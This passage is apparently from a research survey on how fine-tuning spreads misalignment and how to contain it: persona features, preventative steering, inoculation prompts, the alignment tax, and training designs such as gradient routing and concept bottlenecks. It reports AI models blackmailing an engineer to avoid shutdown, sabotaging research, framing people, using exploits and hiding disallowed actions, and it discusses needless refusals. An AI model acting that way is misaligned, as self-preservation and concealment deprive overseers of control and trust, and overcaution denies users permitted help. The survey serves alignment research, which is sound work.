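A commenter replied that models are very good at telling when a question is medical and could treat unclear cases as medical. That seems right to me, and the researchers hadn't tested the explanation. The measurements show that the general solution is more efficient, but not why.

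The finding has some independent support. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, hoping training would settle on a different solution. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

### A character, or a matter of distance

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that a model learns from its training text. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature that became more active responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Steering towards this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this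 account, fine-tuning strengthens a character who would give bad advice, because that makes the model more likely to produce the training examples, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones to near their original rates. A search of a million web documents for text related to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

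*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character. The researchers used 822 chatbot prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer. In the model before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. There was almost no such pattern in the original models (-0.07) or in models that had only received a system prompt telling them to be evil.

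The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of -0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

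The correlation probably looks tighter than it would for single prompts, because Li and colleagues chose the best layer and averaged prompts in groups of up to 20. A gradual decline with distance also doesn't rule out a character, since a model might adopt one more fully on prompts like those it was trained on. The lack of a common direction is harder to reconcile with the work of Wang and colleagues, who found their toxic persona feature in every misaligned model they examined, including the one trained on code. Perhaps the feature is one shared component of directions that otherwise differ, but nobody seems to have tested this on the same models.

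If distance predicts the spread, a developer can find the prompts most at risk before training begins. If the spread instead comes from a character the model adopts, monitoring a few features may give the earliest warning. In Wang and colleagues' data mixtures, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

### Steering during training

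Chen and colleagues (2025) used persona vectors, which are steering vectors for single character traits, for preventative steering. Counterintuitively, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as "evil", during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the examples of evil answers come from a model with an "evil" system prompt, and the helpful ones come from the same model with a "helpful" prompt.

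Suppose the model's normal activation reading for evil is 0, and the bad examples fit best when it is 4. Ordinary training changes the weights until the reading reaches 4. If the developer adds a vector that raises the reading by 4 during training, the examples already fit, so training doesn't push the weights in that direction. The reading returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector added 6 instead, training would push the weights the other way, and the reading would be -2 after the vector was removed.

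Although this could harm models trained on good data, it did not appear to in a preliminary test. A member of Chen's group fine-tuned a model on correct medical answers with an evil vector strong enough to prevent misalignment in a harder case. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 72.4 before training and 68.8 after the same training without the vector. Its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without the vector. The vector therefore seems to have prevented a small loss of general knowledge from ordinary fine-tuning, although this was a single informal test.

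Concept-ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), removes the unwanted direction during training instead of adding to it. If the direction is a unit vector $c$, the model trains with $h - (h\cdot c)\,c$ in place of the activation $h$. Changes along $c$ then have no effect on the loss, so training doesn't push the model toward them. The developer has no steering strength to set and so can't set it too high, but still has to know which concept to remove before seeing what goes wrong.

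### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting can produce a similar effect by adding a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait to the training data, which otherwise stays the same. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4.1 with mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later questions in English but still often in capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

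The prompt makes the trait likely before any training happens, so the examples do less to change the model's default behaviour. For example, a model told to speak Spanish is already likely to do so, and training on Spanish responses does little to make Spanish its default. The prompt has to describe the trait for this to work. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless opinions about art, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A prompt that mentioned code but not its flaws had no such effect.

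Inoculation separates traits imperfectly. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn less well to write in capital letters, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Certain system prompts about code security also brought back the suppressed broad misalignment, even though they contained no request for it. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts included a request for brevity, the model learned almost all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. In some of their tests, though, the prompt called for more of a trait than the examples contained, and training then pushed the model away from that trait.

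### Comparing the remedies

Kaczér and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same four datasets. Harmful answers within the trained subject represent the narrow change a developer wants to keep, so a good method scores low in the first results column and high in the last. The figures are averages over the four datasets for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject |
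|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| With preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| With selected safe examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Preventative steering stopped the spread best but also blocked much of the narrow learning. In the legal advice case, harmful answers to legal questions fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. This happens because the model learns little, whether narrow or broad, from examples that the evil vector already accounts for.

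The KL penalty did worse here than in Turner and colleagues' experiment because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning data, so it limited the wanted change as well as the unwanted one. On algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model with the penalty stayed at 0% to 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so it may seriously hinder learning only when the new task contradicts what the model has already learned.

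Inoculation was much less effective on this model than on GPT-4.1. It worked better on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so its effectiveness may depend on how well a model understands the prompt.

The method in the last row mixes in 5% of ordinary question-and-answer pairs, chosen by comparing an aligned model with several deliberately misaligned ones. The score for each pair is

$$s = \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon},$$

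where the two losses measure how unlikely the misaligned and aligned models find the answer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. High-scoring answers are those that a misaligned model would be reluctant to give. The researchers also removed refusals, which had made the fine-tuned model incoherent. This gave the best overall balance, though the text was still far less coherent than with steering or the penalty, and each result comes from a single run.

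Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning. Without steering, training a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With an evil vector added at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. An inoculation prompt did not cause this problem. The vector may have left too few good answers to reward, because the model had to write its own answers while steered, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it copies answers that someone else wrote.

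### When training doesn't spread far enough

Developers of safety training usually worry that its effects won't spread far enough. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

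Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on cases like the tests didn't improve results on separate automated audits. Such training is risky because it removes the test failures that would alert developers to the problem, while leaving most of the problem in place.

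The model did better with a quite different dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant never has to act, and nobody threatens to shut it down. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, 1/28 the size of the largest set of dilemmas, the model reached the same rate of about 1%. It also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audits.

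Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour generalises better than demonstrating the behaviour. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, because Claude had also rewritten every piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. The quality of the advice clearly mattered a lot, but it is harder to tell how much the change of setting added.

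In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for similar training. Documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in settings similar to those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. The two results may not conflict, since the documents, models and later training all differed, but a developer can't count on the effect lasting.

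Models also still misbehave outside the tests. In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents could have other causes, so they don't establish that alignment training failed to generalise. One of the Anthropic interpretability team's aims is now to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

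### The alignment tax

Safety training can also spread into abilities that have nothing to do with safety. Researchers call the resulting loss the alignment tax, or safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it for reasoning as

$$T = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $J$ is the model's average score on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards.

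The tax can be large in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of refusals, one with a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal and the other with a long chain of thought. The table shows average accuracy on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions.

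| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe, but its accuracy fell below its level before reasoning training. The short refusals may have unintentionally taught it to stop thinking early. With the long refusals it lost much less accuracy, but nearly a third of its answers to harmful questions were still harmful. Models could also lose accuracy without becoming safer. After training on the long refusals, another model, LIMO-32B, dropped from 49.5% to 41.4% on the science questions, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

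The trade-off looked unavoidable to Huang and colleagues, but one of their results suggested a way to avoid it. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model lost only 1 point on the science questions after training on the long refusals, which were written by a related DeepSeek model. The loss may have been smaller because the data already resembled the model's own reasoning. However, the training also reduced harmful answers by less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

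*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this idea. Rewriting safety examples to match the model's style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one dataset and 21.2% on another, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and kept the safety gains. The model lost more reasoning ability when the original examples were further from its own style. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from training the model to imitate text unlike its own, rather than from making it safer.

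Sun and colleagues change the training step instead. They train on safety and reasoning tasks together and compute a gradient for each, $g_s$ and $g_r$, which give the direction of change that each objective calls for. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

With $g_s = (-2, 3)$ and $g_r = (1, 0)$, the result is (0, 3). The projection removes the part of the safety step that would have undone the reasoning step and keeps the rest. On models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the full method improved safety and reduced needless refusals without lowering general reasoning ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a similar projection.

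The formula rules out a loss only for very small steps, and only on reasoning tasks like those in the training batch. A model could still get worse at translation or fiction. AlphaSteer has a similar limit, because its null space protects only the kinds of prompt a developer has collected. Training on reasoning at the same time can also hide a loss, because $T$ is zero whenever the gains from that training outweigh the damage.

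Reviews of this work have become less pessimistic. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the tax as inevitable and notes that a slight loss remained even with methods designed to reduce it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) starts safety training earlier, by adding synthetic documents about AI behaviour to a model's original training data, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

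## Training models so that parts can be controlled separately

A developer can also influence where a model stores what it learns by changing training from the start. If everything the model knew about breaking into computers were in a known set of weights, the developer could delete those weights and leave the rest alone. The usual objection is that models are generally capable because their tasks share weights, so separating tasks should make a model worse. The size of this loss seems to depend on how much of the model the developer tries to separate.

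### Reserving weights for one subject

In ordinary training, the gradient from each piece of text can change every weight in the model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block parts of the gradient depending on the text. At a chosen layer, they replace the activation $h$ with

$$h' = m \odot h + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{sg}(h).$$

The mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the training program treat a value as a constant. The model's output doesn't change, because $h'$ equals $h$. But no gradient flows back through a coordinate where the mask is zero, so the text can't change earlier weights through that coordinate.

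In one experiment, researchers trained a model of 303 million parameters on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", a mask restricted the gradient to one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, they could steer the model towards California by adding a single number to that coordinate. The coordinate also favoured "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although only "California" had been routed there.

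Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Their explanation is that once a coordinate represents something useful, the model also uses it on related text, so training does less to teach the model the same thing elsewhere. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it also makes control coarser, so a developer who turned up the coordinate for California might also get some text about Oregon.

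To remove knowledge of a subject, researchers route it to certain neurons during training and delete those neurons afterward. In a model of 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "pathogens", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons was not selective at first, raising loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of ordinary training and tried to restore the virology knowledge by training on two examples. Loss ended 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, or about 20% and 3% higher perplexity.

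### Selective gradient masking

The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025), a project from Anthropic and its fellows programme, blocks updates to the weights instead of blocking gradients at the activations. This disrupts the rest of training less, and less knowledge of the subject ends up in other weights. The table shows the rule for a model whose knowledge of biology should be removable.

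| Training text | Change to ordinary training | Updates reserved weights | Updates other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Discard the gradient for the other weights | Yes | No |
| Labelled as another subject | Switch the reserved weights off | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled | None | Yes | Yes |

The second row teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights, so that it still works when the developer sets them to zero.

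For their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, along with one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

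After the deletion, the masked model predicted biology articles worse than either filtered model. Its loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment fell between theirs, so it had learned more from those neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but had picked up less biology from them than the weakly filtered one. On general subjects such as history and culture, it was slightly worse than a model trained normally on everything, a gap equivalent to training with about 5% to 6% less compute.

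The loss of general ability was greater in a smaller test, where the researchers removed Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model's English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data that was 80% of the way through training.

### When the labels are wrong

Masking is mainly useful because real labels miss some of the unwanted text. If labels were perfect, a developer could just filter all of it out, but a model trained on filtered data learns in full from any text the filter misses. In the bilingual test, the researchers deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

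This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Absorption may explain why the leakage was so small. When the researchers switched off all masking and measured the gradients, Spanish text still mostly changed the reserved weights. The trend is encouraging, but 64 million parameters is tiny, and it would be risky to assume the trend holds for a model thousands of times larger.

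*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known work on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. Shilov and colleagues report that its classifier caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous. The filter removed over 8% of the training data. If the classifier was equally precise across the whole dataset, the filter removed harmless text amounting to at least 4% of the training data.

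Filtering seems to remove knowledge more thoroughly than unlearning a trained model. In the Wikipedia test, the researchers retrained each model on biology until it matched a model that had never had biology removed. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models both needed 92 million. The masked model may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly weaker in general. In the later stages, it relearned biology at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model that the researchers had stopped training early, at the same general loss.

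*Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can still use dangerous information that a user pastes into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of masked models. Masking has the practical advantage of producing two models from a single training run, one with the reserved weights, for trusted users such as medical researchers, and one without them, for everyone else.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

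Unlike masking, which lets a developer delete part of a model, concept-bottleneck models are meant to let users adjust how strongly individual concepts affect the output. Just before the model outputs a token, its activation passes through a layer in which each neuron stands for a named concept, such as "sport". The step from this layer to the token scores is linear, so a concept's effect on a token's score is the concept's activation multiplied by a weight. If "sport" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 for the token "goal", it adds 1.5 to that token's score. If a user sets the activation to 10, it adds 5.

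A model needs more information to write a sentence than a few named concepts can hold, so designers add unnamed neurons. But these neurons can also learn a named concept, such as sport, and the model may then ignore the neuron named for it. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, prevent this with adversarial training. A classifier learns to identify the concept from the unnamed neurons, and training adjusts those neurons until the classifier does no better than chance.

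They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B this way on four text collections. The table shows how often steered text belonged to the requested category, with and without the contest, and how its perplexity compared with that of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama.

| Collection | Categories | Correct category, with contest | Correct category, without | Perplexity, with contest | Perplexity, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
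| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Naming a neuron is not enough to make it a useful control. Sun and colleagues think the differences in perplexity are too small to affect quality, since broken text can score around 500. They may be right, although perplexity roughly doubled on Yelp. The tests also involve at most 14 concepts and no general benchmarks, so we can't tell from them whether the model lost other abilities.

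### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, has built the idea into a model from the start of training and at a much larger scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. Another model labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. Steerling splits each final activation into three parts,

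$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of named concept $i$ and $K_i$ is its direction. The second sum represents the unnamed concepts in the same way. There are three times as many of these, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Training rewards correct concept labels and penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts. It also drops the remainder at random, so the model doesn't rely on it too much.

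The table compares Steerling with ordinary models of similar size. It shows results on seven general benchmarks for the base versions and six for the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, with some overlap.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
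| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so Steerling's lower scores may not be due to its concepts. Madsen and colleagues give a cleaner comparison for smaller models, which they trained with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. Loss fell slightly faster with added computing when the layer was present, but they think this is misleading, because the layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and makes the smallest models perform worse. The results are decent evidence that the penalty doesn't grow with scale, though they don't measure it at 8 billion parameters.

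The control itself is less impressive. On a 0-to-2 scale, steering the model after its main training scored 1.07 for presence of the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better balance. About a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength. The researchers thought this was because the model had not been steered during training, so they added short phases that trained it to respond to steering. Together with other changes to the training, these phases raised the steering scores to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. In a separate comparison, the added phases left general benchmark scores almost unchanged.

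Even when each concept has its own direction, the directions can overlap, and suppressing a concept can also have side effects. A developer can suppress a concept by subtracting its direction, but this raises the score of any token that points the opposite way. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers therefore lower only the scores of tokens that the concept promotes.

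In March 2026, *Interpretability without actionability* tested Steerling's concept controls on a medical task, along with other internal methods on Qwen 2.5 7B. It concluded that such methods can't correct a model's errors, even when the model represents the relevant information almost perfectly.

### A separate channel for control

A named concept inside the model still depends on an activation that the user's text helped to produce. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give the control signal its own input. To see why this might help, suppose a model has learned from two sources $f$, an encyclopedia and a forum. Its prediction for the next token $x$ after the context $c$ is

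$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_f p(x\mid c,f)\,p(f\mid c).$$

Suppose a slang word has a 2% chance in forum posts and none in the encyclopedia. A model that assigns a 10% probability to the text being a forum post gives the word a 0.2% chance. A few chatty sentences could raise the forum probability to 90% and the word's chance to 1.8%. If the developer sets $f$ to "encyclopedia" through a separate input, the word's chance stays at zero however chatty the context becomes.

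Their model, Mancelle-3B, uses 844 groups of features from a sparse autoencoder instead of two sources. During training, a separate network reads a partial list of the features that are present or absent in the next stretch of text, roughly 256 tokens long, and passes this to the main model through a channel that the main model can't write to. The list helps predict what comes next, so the main model learns to use it. In use, the main model predicts its own list for each stretch, which a developer can override.

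When steered, Mancelle-3B expressed requested concepts about as strongly as prompted models with much better training, though its text was lower in quality. Hostile text in the prompt removed less of its steering than it did with the other methods, but an attacker who could write directly to the model's internals weakened its steering about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. In the fairest test, which used smaller models trained on the same data, the 412-million-parameter version beat a conventional 399-million-parameter model on both strength and robustness.

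Mancelle had somewhat lower general ability than Pythia-2.8B, a conventional model of similar size fine-tuned on similar data. It scored 35.0% on MMLU against Pythia's 38.6%, so its margin over guessing was about a quarter smaller. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, which they repeated nearly ten times to reduce the computing needed for labelling. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computing as the training run itself.

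### Keeping most weights at zero

The methods described so far separate chosen subjects or concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, try to separate everything at once. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to very few others.

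The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still perform it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. The circuit is about as easy to understand as any part of a language model, but it uses only nine of the 41 connections its main components have to the rest of the network. Editing those components to change how the model closes strings could therefore affect other behaviour too.

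At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, so the trade-off improves with scale. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones.

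Sparse models might still help to edit ordinary ones. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

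A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary models. It also used small models.

### Whether separation costs generality

The objection about sharing has a sound basis. Knowing how to make a biological weapon mostly consists of knowing biology, so a model can't keep all its knowledge of biology and know nothing about making such a weapon. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it. They claim only that gradient routing could make this tradeoff less severe. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may help a model, in which case separating its parts completely would hurt its performance even with better training methods.

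But Cloud and colleagues argue that safety may not require complete separation. Control over a few properties, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity for deception, might be enough. The computing requirements fit this argument fairly well. Reserving a small part of a model for biology took about 5% of the computing budget, while making nearly all the weights sparse required at least 100 times the budget. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from different models and methods. Results from Steerling also fit the argument. When its developers tried forcing every prediction through the named and unnamed concepts, with no remainder, the model lost so much ability that they put the remainder back.

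Selective masking also allows some sharing. When the model trains on labelled biology text, it runs with all its weights and only the updates are restricted, so biology can build on what the model has learned about language, chemistry or statistics. Sharing is restricted mainly in the other direction, because the rest of the model has to work without the biology weights. This seems to suit a specialised subject that little else depends on, but not something like arithmetic, which many other subjects use.

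Deception is harder to isolate than biology because a classifier can't pick it out by vocabulary. Cloud and colleagues ran the nearest test, on a toy problem. They trained an agent to walk to two kinds of square on a small grid, routing each behaviour to its own part of the network, and could then steer the agent towards the kind they wanted. With labels for 5% of the squares, their method did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. Nobody has shown that honesty in a language model can be separated this neatly.

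The developer also has to choose what to separate before training begins. Mancelle and Steerling reduce this problem by offering hundreds or thousands of concepts, but users usually complain about needless refusals after the model is in use. To address the prop-knife problem, a developer would have needed to label text about stage props before training.
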